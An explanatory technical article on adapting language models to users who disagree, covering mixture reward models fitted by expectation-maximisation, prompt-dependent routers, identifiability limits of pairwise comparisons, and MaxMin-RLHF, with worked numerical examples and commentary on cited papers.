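# Mixture Reward Models and Model Merging for Individual Preference Weights

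## Reward models, policies and three kinds of weight

Mixture reward models and model merging are methods for adapting a language model to people who disagree about what makes a good answer. Developers usually finish a chatbot's training with human judgements. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer and gives each answer a numerical score, and the language model then learns to write answers that score well. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), ordinarily uses one reward model for everyone. A mixture reward model replaces it with several, one for each group of people with similar tastes. Model merging uses a separate reward model for each objective, such as helpfulness or brevity. Developers train one copy of the language model per objective and combine the copies in proportions that suit a given user. Researchers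 ran the founding experiments in 2023 and 2024, on models that are small by today's standards. Either method works for a user only if the weights they choose, or that a system assigns to them, produce the answers they prefer.

### One prompt, two users

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives "I'm struggling with a loss" as an example of a prompt that divides people. Some users want a reply that affirms their faith and others want a secular one. Suppose that Ana wants the religious answer, Ben wants the secular one, and the chatbot can also write a blend of the two. In this example, with invented numbers, Ana picks the religious answer over the blended one 73% of the time, and the blended one over the secular one 95% of the time. Ben's percentages are the same, but with the religious and secular answers swapped.

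A standard dataset pools such choices without recording who made them. Ana chooses the blended answer over the religious one in 27% of comparisons and Ben does in 95%, which averages to 61%. The blended answer also beats the secular one 61% of the time, and the religious and secular answers beat each other equally often. A reward model trained on the pool therefore ranks the blended answer first and ties the other two, even though each user would choose their favourite over the blended answer about three times in four.

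Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a single reward model fitted to people with hidden differences ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory that measures the average chance that an answer beats the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score, so real reward models only approximate this ranking. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the Borda count favours broad acceptability over strong support, which can give bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones.

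If Bens outnumber Anas four to one, the secular answer ranks first and the religious one last, so the smaller group loses out. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot where most users are well-off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Because a tally of choices doesn't record how much each one mattered, the chatbot learns to mention the grant less, even though the majority gains only slightly and poorer students lose a great deal.

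Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among candidate answers to everyday prompts, and found that values varied widely within every country. The English answers of 21 language models clustered around secular and self-expressive values and covered only 41% of the human preference scores.

### What comparisons determine, and what they leave open

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns two scores into a probability of choice. Write r(x, y) for the reward of answer y to prompt x. Then

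P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

If Ana's rewards are 2 for the religious answer, 1 for the blended one and −2 for the secular one, the gap between the religious and blended answers is 1, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 0.73, the figure used above. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo, who wrote of "playing strengths" in 1929, and to Bradley and Terry's formal treatment of 1952. For language models, a neural network computes the reward, and training adjusts the network until it gives high probability to the choices people made.

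The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding 10 to all three of Ana's rewards leaves every probability the same. The added constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, so a reward of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another gives no reason to think the first answer is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that these constants don't affect ordinary training, because rewards that differ only by a constant per prompt lead to the same best policy. (A policy is a language model seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.) The constants do matter when a nonlinear function is applied to the reward. For that reason, *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) first subtracts the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt.

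The scale of the reward is harder to interpret. A gap of 1 corresponds to choosing one answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 to choosing it 95% of the time. The larger gap may mean that a person cares more, or only that they choose more consistently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days and picked the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If each participant had a fixed chance of picking their favourite on each occasion, that chance would be about 80% (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.4. Agreement was 73.9% where people had first called an answer "much" better and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly" better, which by the same rough arithmetic gives gaps of 1.7 and 0.9. Consistency does seem to carry some information about strength of feeling, but 75 comparisons from ten people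 are too few to show how much.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, separate the two by adding a temperature τ, which is small for decisive people and large for erratic ones. Choices depend only on a user's weights divided by τ, so doubling both the weights and the temperature has no observable effect. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 removes this ambiguity, but the units of the different reward models still need to be made comparable. If annotators agree readily about brevity and waver about helpfulness, the brevity rewards will spread more widely, and "equal" weights will favour brevity. Shen and colleagues divide each reward by its standard deviation. This is a sensible convention, but a user who asks for "half helpfulness, half brevity" may have a different trade-off in mind.

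Some patterns of choice don't fit any set of scores. In rock-paper-scissors, each option beats one rival and loses to the other, and Fang and colleagues note that assigning each option a score can't reproduce this pattern. A group's choices can form such a cycle even when every member has a consistent ranking, which is another reason to be wary of using one reward for a whole population.

### From a reward to a policy

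Training starts from a reference model, the policy as it stood before preference training. The usual goal is to find the policy π that maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference model and is zero when the two are identical. A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point. (Halpern and colleagues define β the other way up, so in their survey a large β means a strong push towards reward.) The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on. Rafailov and colleagues restate the known solution:

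π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the reference model gives the religious answer 10% of the time, the blended one 30% and the secular one 60%. With β = 1 and Ana's rewards, the three products are 0.1 × e² = 0.74, 0.3 × e = 0.82 and 0.6 × e^(−2) = 0.08. Their sum, 1.64, is Z(x), and dividing each product by it gives the column headed "Ana's reward" below. The pooled reward, fitted to Ana's and Ben's choices together, is 0.45 for the blended answer and 0 for the others.

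| Answer | Reference model | Ana's reward | Ben's reward | Pooled reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | 10% | 45% | under 1% | 9% |
| Blended | 30% | 50% | 15% | 40% |
| Secular | 60% | 5% | 84% | 51% |

Training on the pooled reward barely changes the policy, and Ana's favourite becomes slightly rarer than before training. Even training on her own reward leaves her favourite in second place, because the reference model rarely produces it. Halving β to 0.5 raises the religious answer to 71%. The policy thus depends on both the user's preferences and the starting model's tendencies, which can be strong. Zhang and colleagues found that in 60–80% of cases, none of a model's four sampled answers expressed traditional values, or none expressed values centred on security.

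Halving β has the same effect as doubling every reward, so the uncertain scale of the reward directly affects the policy's behaviour. Wang and colleagues compare an answer that beats a good reference answer 99% of the time with one that beats it 99.9% of the time. Few readers would notice the difference, but at β = 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the probability of the better answer relative to the other by ten.

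The formula describes the best policy among all conceivable distributions. A real network, trained for a limited time, gets somewhere near it.

### Weighted rewards and the Pareto front

With several objectives, each user needs a way to trade one against another. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, use the common device: a list of preference weights w, none negative and summing to 1, and a weighted reward

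r_w(x, y) = w₁ r₁(x, y) + w₂ r₂(x, y) + …

Ana's rewards can represent an objective of religious comfort, and Ben's an objective of secular comfort. Carla sets her weights at 0.7 for religious comfort and 0.3 for secular comfort. Her weighted rewards are 0.8 for the religious answer, 1.0 for the blended one and −0.8 for the secular one, so the blended answer scores highest even though she gave religious comfort more than twice the weight of secular comfort. The religious answer scores highest only when the weight on religious comfort exceeds 0.75. This will surprise a user who expects 70% to mean "mostly religious answers", but it isn't caused by a training error.

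A developer can serve Carla directly by training a policy on her weighted reward. Papers call this retraining baseline MORL (multi-objective reinforcement learning) or MORLHF (the same, with human feedback). It needs a new training run for every setting of the weights, which methods that combine already trained models are designed to avoid.

In a sum, a high score on one objective also makes up for a low score on another. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one answer beats a reference answer 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness. A second answer beats the reference 45% of the time on one quality and 99% on the other. When these rates are converted to rewards and added up, the two answers get the same total. Someone who needs an answer to be both helpful and harmless would pick the balanced one, but preference weights alone can't express that requirement. Wang and colleagues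 propose a transformed reward that favours the balanced answer by a factor of about 1.8, assuming that people judge the two qualities independently.

Researchers usually compare methods by their Pareto fronts. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) defines the Pareto front as the set of policies that cannot be improved on one reward without loss on another. If three policies score (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3) on helpfulness and brevity, they can all lie on the front, but a policy at (1.5, 1.5) cannot, because (2, 2) is better on both. Nobody knows the true front for a real language model, so Rame and colleagues compare the fronts that different methods reach under the same training procedure. A good front shows that attractive trade-offs are available, but not that users will get the ones they ask for. A method could trace a perfect front and still give Carla a policy that matches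 Ben's preferences instead of hers.

### Three quantities that papers call weights

| Quantity | What it multiplies | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture proportions, η | Each group's probability of choosing an answer | How many people belong to each group |
| Preference weights, w | Each objective's reward | How much one user cares about each objective |
| Merging coefficients, λ | The parameters of each trained model | How to build one model out of several |

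Mixture proportions describe a population. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) write the pooled chance of preferring an answer as the average of the groups' chances, weighted by each group's share η, and show that a single reward model fits exactly this average. They also prove that the reward has a minimum error for any group with sufficiently distinct preferences, and that this minimum grows as the group's share shrinks. When nobody has recorded who belongs to which group, the expectation-maximisation algorithm can estimate the shares along with the groups' reward models.

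The weights η give the sizes of groups in the population, whereas w gives one user's preferences. They are easy to confuse because both are non-negative and sum to 1, but a group's size doesn't indicate what any one member wants. If half the population is like Ana and half is like Ben, the pooled reward puts the blended answer 0.45 above the others. For a single user with preference weights of one half each, the blended answer scores 1.0 above the others, and a policy trained on her weighted reward gives it 54% of the time, compared with 40% under the pooled reward. The results differ because the pool averages choices, whereas her weights average scores, and the function σ that converts scores into choice probabilities is nonlinear.

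Merging coefficients, written λ, are used to combine specialised policies, each trained from the reference model on a single objective. Rame and colleagues multiply the parameters of each specialised policy by its λ and add the results to get a new model. This definition does not specify how λ relates to the preference weights w. Rame and colleagues suggest either setting them equal or trying several values of λ and keeping the one that scores best on held-out prompts. Shen and colleagues set them equal, but state as a separate assumption that a user's true weights are also the coefficients that maximise that user's weighted reward.

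The notation is easy to confuse. Rame and colleagues write μ for preference weights and λ for merging coefficients, while *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) uses λ for the numbers that multiply rewards. Fang and colleagues write ω for mixture proportions. Rame and colleagues also use "weights" in its everyday sense of a neural network's parameters.

### From taste to verdict

To personalise an answer, a system uses weights that represent the user's taste. The weights determine the combined policy, which produces answers that the user then judges. Each of these links can fail independently of the others.

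To turn a taste into weights, the user has to state numbers or a system has to infer them from choices, which people repeat only about two times in three. A taste may also depend on something for which no objective exists, or be incompatible with the trade-offs that a weighted sum imposes. Turning the weights into a policy requires choosing λ or some other way to combine the models, such as mixing their predictions while the answer is written. The answers then vary by chance, because a policy is a distribution. Even a policy trained on Ana's own reward gives her the secular answer one time in twenty.

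The link from answers to verdict gets the least attention, and there is some reason to worry about it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a test in which 87 people compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal memories and one without. The researchers had selected queries on which memory changed the answer substantially. Under ordinary instructions, people preferred the personalised answer in 38.7% of comparisons and the plain one in 41.9%, and called the rest about the same. When the instructions pushed the model to personalise wherever possible, the plain answer led by 49.3% to 34.6%. The test used memories rather than weight vectors, so it doesn't show that weights fail in the same way. The stand-ins that researchers often use for users also did poorly. On clear-cut preferences, a language model acting as judge predicted the person's choice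 59.6% of the time, and ready-made reward models averaged 58.8%. Both favoured the personalised answers considerably more often than people did.

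## Fitting several reward models to people who disagree

A mixture reward model starts from the assumption that a population contains a few groups, each with its own reward, and that nobody has recorded who belongs to which. With K groups, the chance that a person picked at random prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = η₁ × σ(r₁(x, y₁) − r₁(x, y₂)) + … + η_K × σ(r_K(x, y₁) − r_K(x, y₂)).

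Each term is the Bradley-Terry probability for one group, multiplied by that group's share η. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a single Bradley-Terry model can't always reproduce such a mixture. For example, a population with four Bens to every Ana chooses the religious answer over the blended one 18% of the time, and the blended answer over the secular one 41% of the time. Scores that fit both figures predict that the religious answer beats the secular one 13% of the time. The true figure is 21%, because nearly every Ana chooses the religious answer.

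To fit the mixture, a developer needs to know who belongs to each group before training an ordinary reward model on it, but finding the groups depends on knowing which reward model best fits each person. The expectation-maximisation algorithm (EM) starts from a guess and alternates between matching people to reward models and training the models.

### Assigning people and refitting the models

Chakraborty and colleagues give a simple version of the procedure. It needs comparisons tagged with an identifier for the person who made them, a number of groups, and a pretrained reward model for each group. It then repeats two steps:

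1. Assign. For each person, take the probability that a reward model gives to each of their choices, and multiply these probabilities together. The person joins the group whose model has the largest product.
2. Refit. Train each reward model, with the ordinary loss, on the comparisons of the people now in its group.

The loop ends when it meets a convergence criterion, such as nobody changing groups. This is "hard" assignment, because each person belongs entirely to one group at a time.

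The soft version assigns people by probability. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, compute for each person and each group k

γ_k = η_k × (product under model k) / (sum of the same quantity over all groups).

This is Bayes' rule, with the group's share η_k as the prior probability. In the refitting step, each person's comparisons train every model, weighted by γ_k. The new η_k is the average of γ_k over everyone. Chidambaram and colleagues train policies instead of reward models, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO adjusts the policy itself to fit people's choices and takes β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) as the reward. The assignment step works the same way in both cases.

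For example, suppose a user has made three choices. Model 1 gives these choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and model 2 gives them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. Multiplying each model's probabilities gives 0.504 and 0.072, so the choices are seven times as likely under model 1. The soft version's confidence depends on the group sizes and the number of choices.

| Choices used | Share of group 1 | Share of group 2 | Probability that the user is in group 1 |
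|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| All three | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| First only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| First only | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.33 |

Hard assignment puts this user in group 1 in all four cases, because Chakraborty and colleagues' rule leaves out η. In the last case that is probably wrong. With few choices per person, the rule will tend to place members of a large group in a small one whenever a choice or two happens to fit. Leaving out η matters less as the number of choices grows. If every choice were twice as likely under model 1 as under model 2, five choices would raise the probability of group 1 from 0.5 to 0.97, and ten would raise it to 0.999.

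The product also assumes that a person's choices are independent once the group is fixed, so a quirk that shows up in ten comparisons counts as ten separate pieces of evidence. Chidambaram and colleagues also assume that prompts are unrelated to taste, which holds if researchers assign prompts at random. Users of a real chatbot write their own. If Anas ask about grief and Bens ask about spreadsheets, the topic alone is good evidence of who is asking, but the formula doesn't use it.

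### Opposite groups and ordinary ones

Chakraborty and colleagues tested their procedure by using GPT-4 to simulate the annotators, with prompts that described what each group liked. Each group had 30 users for training and 10 for testing. For each of three pairs of groups, the researchers combined the 60 training users into one dataset and fitted two reward models. After the fourth iteration, the procedure had put every user in the right group in all three datasets.

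The test was easy because the researchers built each pair of groups to want opposite things, told the algorithm there were two groups, and used annotators that each followed one of two prompts. The result shows that the loop works when the groups are as distinct as possible, but it is little evidence of how well the loop would work for people who differ by degrees.

The researchers also used the same data to train a single reward model instead of a mixture. They varied the ratio of the two groups and measured the model's held-out accuracy, the share of unseen comparisons it predicted correctly.

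| Majority users per minority user | Accuracy for the minority | Accuracy for the majority | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.6% |
| 2 | 48.8% | 72.8% | 60.8% |
| 6 | 45.2% | 72.4% | 58.8% |
| 10 | 42.0% | 71.6% | 56.8% |

At a ratio of only 2:1, the model already does slightly worse than a coin toss for the minority, and at 10:1 it picks the answer they dislike in 58% of comparisons. The column for both groups is an average that weights each group equally. If the test data had the same 10:1 ratio as the training data, overall accuracy would be 68.9%, about what it was with equal groups, so a developer might not notice how poorly the model does for the minority.

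The first row also suggests that the groups' choices were less opposed than their instructions. When the groups disagree on a pair, a single model can match only one group's choice. If both groups judged the same pairs, the single model's average accuracy of 68.6% means they agreed on at least 37% of the pairs.

Chidambaram and colleagues tried a less contrived division. They built 1,500 simulated users from opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Each user answered 32 questions, with answers drawn at random according to their country's poll results. The researchers used soft EM to train four policies with a 7-billion-parameter language model. Averaged over the four countries, the best policy for each country predicted 73.5% of choices correctly, against 73.0% for one policy trained on everybody. Separate policies trained with the true countries known reached only 74.0%,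 so there was little to gain from any grouping. People within a country also disagree, so nationality is a weak guide to one person's answers.

EM did much better on the researchers' other measure, the reward margin, which is the gap between the rewards that a policy implies for the chosen and the rejected answer. For Pakistan, the margin rose from 1.19 to 1.62. The policies therefore separated the two answers more widely, but their accuracy hardly changed. Both measures also use the best of the four policies for each country, whereas a deployed system would have to choose a policy without knowing which one was best.

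### Starting points and the number of groups

EM improves on an initial guess, but some guesses don't work. If all the models start as identical copies with equal proportions, every person gets the same probability for every group. Every model then trains on the same data with the same weights, so only random variation in training can separate them. Chakraborty and colleagues start with pretrained reward models. Chidambaram and colleagues start with k-means clustering, which groups items by similarity. In a baseline that uses clustering alone, they group people by the average numerical representation of the texts each person preferred. They suggest that annotators' demographics, or a language model's first guess, might give a more robust start.

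A round of soft EM with a proper refit never makes the observed choices less probable under the mixture. It can still stop at a poor grouping, and Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that it may settle at a saddle point, where the slope is zero but a small move in the right direction would improve the fit. Shirali and colleagues say that EM adds significant complexity and lacks guarantees. Running it from several starting points to see whether the same people end up together is a sensible precaution.

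Choosing the number of groups is harder. An extra group can always fit the training data at least as well, so the choice has to rest on other data. Chidambaram and colleagues compared different numbers on a validation set. Accuracy showed no trend, but reward margins either peaked at four groups or rose only slightly beyond that, so they used four for both of their datasets. One dataset covered four countries, but the other had three simulated personalities, so there the method found a workable number rather than the true one. The method also needs a validation set with many choices from a small but diverse set of people, and a developer has to know something about that diversity to collect it.

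There may be no true number of groups, because Chidambaram and colleagues expect that real preferences lie on a continuum. They defend discrete types as an approximation that economists and psychologists have long used. More groups give a finer approximation, but memory grows in proportion to the number of groups and computing time grows at least as fast. In the limit, every user would have a separate weight vector, which needs a different method.

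### Proportions that depend on the prompt

Ana and Ben disagree about how to console someone, but they may want the same answer to a question about tax forms. A mixture with fixed proportions can't express this. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, replace each η_k with a proportion η_k(x) that depends on the prompt. A small network, the router, reads the prompt and outputs the proportions. The reward models are K small scoring layers, or heads, on top of one frozen reward model with 3 billion parameters. Training minimises the average over comparisons of

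−log [η₁(x) × σ(gap under r₁) + … + η_K(x) × σ(gap under r_K)] + 0.5 × [η₁(x) log η₁(x) + … + η_K(x) log η_K(x)].

The first part rewards accurate prediction. The second is smallest when all the proportions are equal, which keeps one head from taking over.

The training data contain no user identifiers, so this mixture groups comparisons rather than people. Shen, Yao and colleagues took pairs of answers rated on several qualities, five in the HelpSteer2 dataset and nine in RPR. They turned each quality's ratings into a separate comparison, removed the pairs for which all the ratings favored the same answer, and pooled the rest without labeling which quality each comparison was based on. A "group" here is closer to a criterion, such as factual accuracy, than to a kind of person.

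The heads specialised. On RPR, one head picked the clearer answer in every test pair and the more factually accurate one in 96%, but the more linguistically creative one in only 28%. With the best head chosen for each quality, accuracy averaged 92.1% on RPR and 81.1% on HelpSteer2, compared with 65.9% and 76.3% for a single reward model. Most of this gain came from having several heads. Making the mixture's proportions depend on the prompt, rather than keeping them fixed, improved the score by a relative 5.5% on RPR and 1.1% on HelpSteer2.

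Picking the best head for each quality requires the test results. In a second stage, Shen, Yao and colleagues trained the router on 50 labelled examples per quality and let it choose based on a written description of what the user wants. Average accuracy on RPR was then 82.2%, about ten percentage points lower than with the best head for each quality. The gap was larger for creativity, where the best head scored 90%, the router 63%, and the single reward model 68%. A system can therefore contain the right reward model for a user and still serve that user worse than a system with one model for everybody. More examples helped, but with 150 per quality the router still scored only 67% on creativity.

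The router learns by a rule closely related to soft assignment. For each labelled example, a head's new weight is proportional to its old weight times p^(1/τ), where p is the probability that the head gave to the user's choice. With τ = 1 this is Bayes' rule again. Shen, Yao and colleagues set τ to 0.001 or 0.0001, which raises p to a power of at least a thousand and gives nearly all the weight to the head with the highest p. The router's training targets are therefore almost hard assignments, each based on a single choice.

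They also varied the number of heads. Too few heads hurt accuracy. For example, five were not enough for RPR, which has nine qualities. Extra heads did little harm in the first stage because redundant ones received low weights, but they made the router harder to train and increased the number of labelled examples it needed. The researchers suggest merging heads whose predictions are highly correlated.

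### When two camps look like one crowd

Like Chakraborty and colleagues, Shen, Yao and colleagues prove that a single reward model has an error that more data can't remove. In the equal mix of Anas and Bens, the religious answer beats the blended one 73% of the time among Anas and 5% among Bens, so the best single prediction, 39%, is badly wrong for both. Their inequality puts the extra loss at no less than 2ρK times the variance between the groups' probabilities, where ρ is a lower limit on every group's share. Here that is 2 × 0.5 × 2 × 0.117 = 0.23, and the actual extra loss is 0.28. (The theorem in the paper first averages each group's probability over pairs of answers. If both answers are independent draws from one policy, as the paper assumes, that average is one half for every group and the variance vanishes, so the inequality is more useful pair by pair.)

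The comparison is with a predictor that knows whether Ana or Ben is choosing. A mixture reward model that doesn't know this also predicts 39%, so the benefit of a mixture depends on data that link choices to people. The standard dataset doesn't identify who made each choice.

Chidambaram and colleagues show how bad this can get. Let half the population have some set of tastes and the other half exactly the opposite. If the first camp's reward gap between two answers is d, the second camp's is −d, and the pooled chance of choosing the first answer is

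0.5 × σ(d) + 0.5 × σ(−d) = 0.5,

whatever d is. Every comparison comes out even. A crowd in which nobody cares produces the same data, and so do two camps that feel twice as strongly. EM will still return two groups if a developer asks for two, but nothing in the data supports that division over any other.

The remedy in the paper's May 2026 version is to ask people for their favourite of three answers. Suppose one camp assigns rewards of 2, 0 and −2 to a formal, a neutral and a casual answer, and the other camp assigns −2, 0 and 2. In pairwise comparisons, every answer beats every other half the time overall. For choices among all three, an extension of Bradley-Terry makes each answer's probability proportional to e raised to its reward. The first camp then chooses the formal answer 87% of the time, the neutral one 12% and the casual one 2%. The other camp's figures are the reverse.

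| Answer | Two opposed camps | One indifferent crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | 44% | 33% |
| Neutral | 12% | 33% |
| Casual | 44% | 33% |

The neutral answer gives the camps away. It wins half its pairwise contests but is hardly anybody's favourite.

The general result comes from econometrics, where Fox and colleagues proved it in 2012 for models of consumer choice. If infinitely many people each choose once from three or more options, their choices uniquely determine the population's distribution of tastes, under some strong conditions. The reward must be a weighted sum of known features of the answer, and those features must vary enough, in every direction around zero, to separate one taste from another. Extreme tastes must be rare enough that the distribution's averages determine it. The answers people see must also be unrelated to their tastes, which again rules out users who write their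 own prompts. Even under these conditions, the theorem identifies only the distribution, not each person's taste, and someone who picks the neutral answer in the example is still equally likely to come from either camp.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on three simulated personalities. Two were exact opposites, each assigned to 30% of users, and the other 40% had the third. Every user made one choice. The figures are the share of test choices that the best policy for each personality predicted correctly.

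| Training | First opposite | Second opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM, choices from two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM, choices from three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate policies, true groups known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

With choices between two options, EM did hardly better than a single policy, as the theory predicts. Choices among three helped the opposed personalities, but closed only about a quarter of the gap to policies given the true groups. Some of that gain may come from the extra information in each choice, which ranks the favourite above two other options instead of one. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain this explains.

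### Linking a person's answers

Shirali and colleagues prove a related result, that no algorithm can always determine from anonymous comparisons which answer has the higher average reward across a population. In one example, 90% of people give answer A a reward of 0.5 and answer B a reward of 1. The other 10% also give A 0.5, but they find B offensive and give it −10. The average reward is 0.5 for A and −0.1 for B, so A should rank first, yet B wins 56% of comparisons. B also wins 56% in a population where everyone prefers it by 0.24, and there it should rank first. No algorithm can use anonymous comparisons of A and B to distinguish these two populations. The theorem extends this to any continuous model of choice with at least two types of user. It also limits mixture reward models, because a method that could recover every group's reward and share from such data could compute the average.

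A divided crowd can be distinguished from an indifferent one if we know which choices came from the same person. In the example with formal and casual answers, someone from either camp who chooses between the formal and the neutral answer twice will pick the same one both times with 79% probability, compared with 50% for someone in the indifferent crowd. Pairs of linked choices are enough to estimate how much the reward gap varies between people. Shirali and colleagues prove that standard estimators can't do this from anonymous data. They use the estimated variance to correct DPO so that its policy better matches the average reward. The correction is approximate and still produces a single policy for everybody.

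Chidambaram and colleagues point out that enough varied comparisons from one person determine that person's reward without any grouping, but the number needed grows with the number of parameters in the reward, which is very large for a realistic model. Grouping is a compromise in which a few dozen choices can be enough to place a person in a group, and the group's pooled data can then train the reward model. The experiment with 60 simulated users was also feasible because the algorithm knew which choices came from the same user.

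Shirali and colleagues also consider the case with the richest data, in which a member of every type judges every pair. They find a loss function that leads DPO to the correct average as data grow, but it learns only from the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that with more than three types, any direct loss with this property must discard the pairs on which types disagree. They tested their loss on an 8-billion-parameter model with three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO policies. To use all the data, they recommend training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the rewards. This is a reason to train several reward models even if a developer plans to release a single policy, provided someone knows which type each annotator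 belongs to.

Disagreement may not come from groups. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider a question on which choices split evenly. The split could mean that everyone is wavering, that half of the people firmly hold each view, or that nobody has a preference and the form made them pick. Anonymous choices between two answers fit all three explanations equally well, but the sensible response is to treat the split as noise in the first case, personalise in the second, and ask a further question in the third.

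Asking the same person again separates wavering from firm disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues define lasting disagreement, τ, as the variance between people's average choices, with the two options coded as +1 and −1. They prove that

τ = 2 × (rate at which two different people disagree − rate at which one person disagrees with their own earlier choice).

In the experiment described earlier, the ten participants who repeated their judgements after three days reversed 32% of them. If two different participants had disagreed 45% of the time (an invented figure), τ would be 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. If they had disagreed 32% of the time, τ would be zero and there would be nothing to personalise. The formula assumes that people judge each comparison afresh the second time. People who remember their first answers will look more consistent than they are, which inflates τ.

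Repeats can't detect people who had no preference. To estimate their share, the form must let people abstain or declare a tie, and the estimate is the fraction who do. In simulations, a simple rule with cut-offs for both quantities chose the right response reliably only when it had both repeats and abstentions. With anonymous choices alone, its accuracy stayed near chance. Saravanan and colleagues generated all of this data from their own model, so the simulations check the mathematics but don't test how real annotators behave.

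*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls decisions of this kind "ballot design", which covers the comparison protocol, the instructions to annotators and the set of answers shown. A better ballot costs money. To guarantee a result on 100 questions with 95% confidence, when every quantity is at least 0.1 from its cut-off, Saravanan and colleagues' formula requires about 30,000 repeated pairs per question. The guarantee is conservative, and their simulations used at most 64. But even 64 is a lot for a chatbot, where most prompts appear only once. A mixture reward model avoids the need for repeats by pooling evidence across prompts, but it has to assume that people who agree on some prompts will also agree on others.

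## Training one policy for the worst-off group

A developer who has fitted several reward models may still want to release a single chatbot, because one policy is cheaper to train, test and run than many. They then need a rule for combining the groups' rewards. For their method, MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues use a rule from the egalitarian tradition in social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. They score a policy by how well it serves the group it serves worst.

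### The objective and the loop

The method looks for the policy π that maximises

(lowest expected reward r_u among the groups u) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The penalty is the same for every group, so only the rewards decide which group is worst off. Training repeats two steps:

1. Find the worst-off group. Score the current policy's answers with every group's reward model, and pick the group with the lowest average.
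2. Take a training step for that group. Update the policy to raise the group's reward minus the penalty, using PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm).

With the rewards used earlier for Ana and Ben and β = 1, the reference model gives Ana an expected reward of −0.7 and Ben 1.3, so the first steps favour Ana. Once her expected reward passes his, the loop switches to Ben, then moves back and forth around the point where the two are equal. The policy at that point gives the religious answer 19% of the time, the blended one 62% and the secular one 19%. Ana and Ben each have an expected reward of 0.62 under this policy.

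*MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to reach a max-min policy without new training and shows that such a policy also maximises a weighted reward. The weights are those that make the best achievable result as low as possible. Here they are 0.72 for Ana and 0.28 for Ben, and they would be the same if people like Ana made up 2% of the population. Ana gets more weight because the reference model rarely writes the answer she likes.

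The rule's main attraction is that it ignores group size, so a small group can't be outvoted. An obvious objection is that, for the same reason, a very small group with unusual tastes can determine most of what everybody else reads.

### What a single reward costs a group

Chakraborty and colleagues motivate the rule with a theorem about ordinary training on one pooled reward. They define a group's alignment gap as the reward, minus the penalty, that the group would get from a policy trained only for it, less what it gets from the policy trained on the pooled reward. The theorem says that

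gap for group u ≥ [λ_ψ / (64 β² L_π)] × ε(1 − η_u) / D².

The share of group u in the population is η_u. Its distinctness, ε, is how much further u's choice probabilities are from those of some group j than any other group's are. With two groups, ε is the distance between their choice probabilities. The remaining symbols are technical constants: D limits the size of the numerical features that the reward model uses, λ_ψ measures how much those features vary, and L_π limits how fast log-probabilities can change. In words, a group loses more from pooled training if its tastes are more distinct and its share is smaller.

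The proof in the appendix doesn't support the printed formula. It uses an earlier lemma to show that the parameters of the pooled reward differ from the group's own by at least ε(1 − η_u) / 4D, then shows that the gap is at least a constant times the square of this difference. Squaring the lemma's bound gives ε²(1 − η_u)² / 16D², but the next line has ε(1 − η_u) / 16D², with only the denominator squared. Both ε and 1 − η_u are below 1, so the printed bound is stronger than the one the proof supports. For a group with a 20% share and ε = 0.5, the printed factor is 0.4 instead of 0.16.

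The proof's step from policies to rewards also needs repair, because it takes the logarithm of the formula for the best policy but leaves out log Z(x). Two rewards that differ by a constant produce the same policy, but without log Z(x) the expression gives a positive gap between the policies. Measuring λ_ψ only on differences between answers to the same prompt should fix this.

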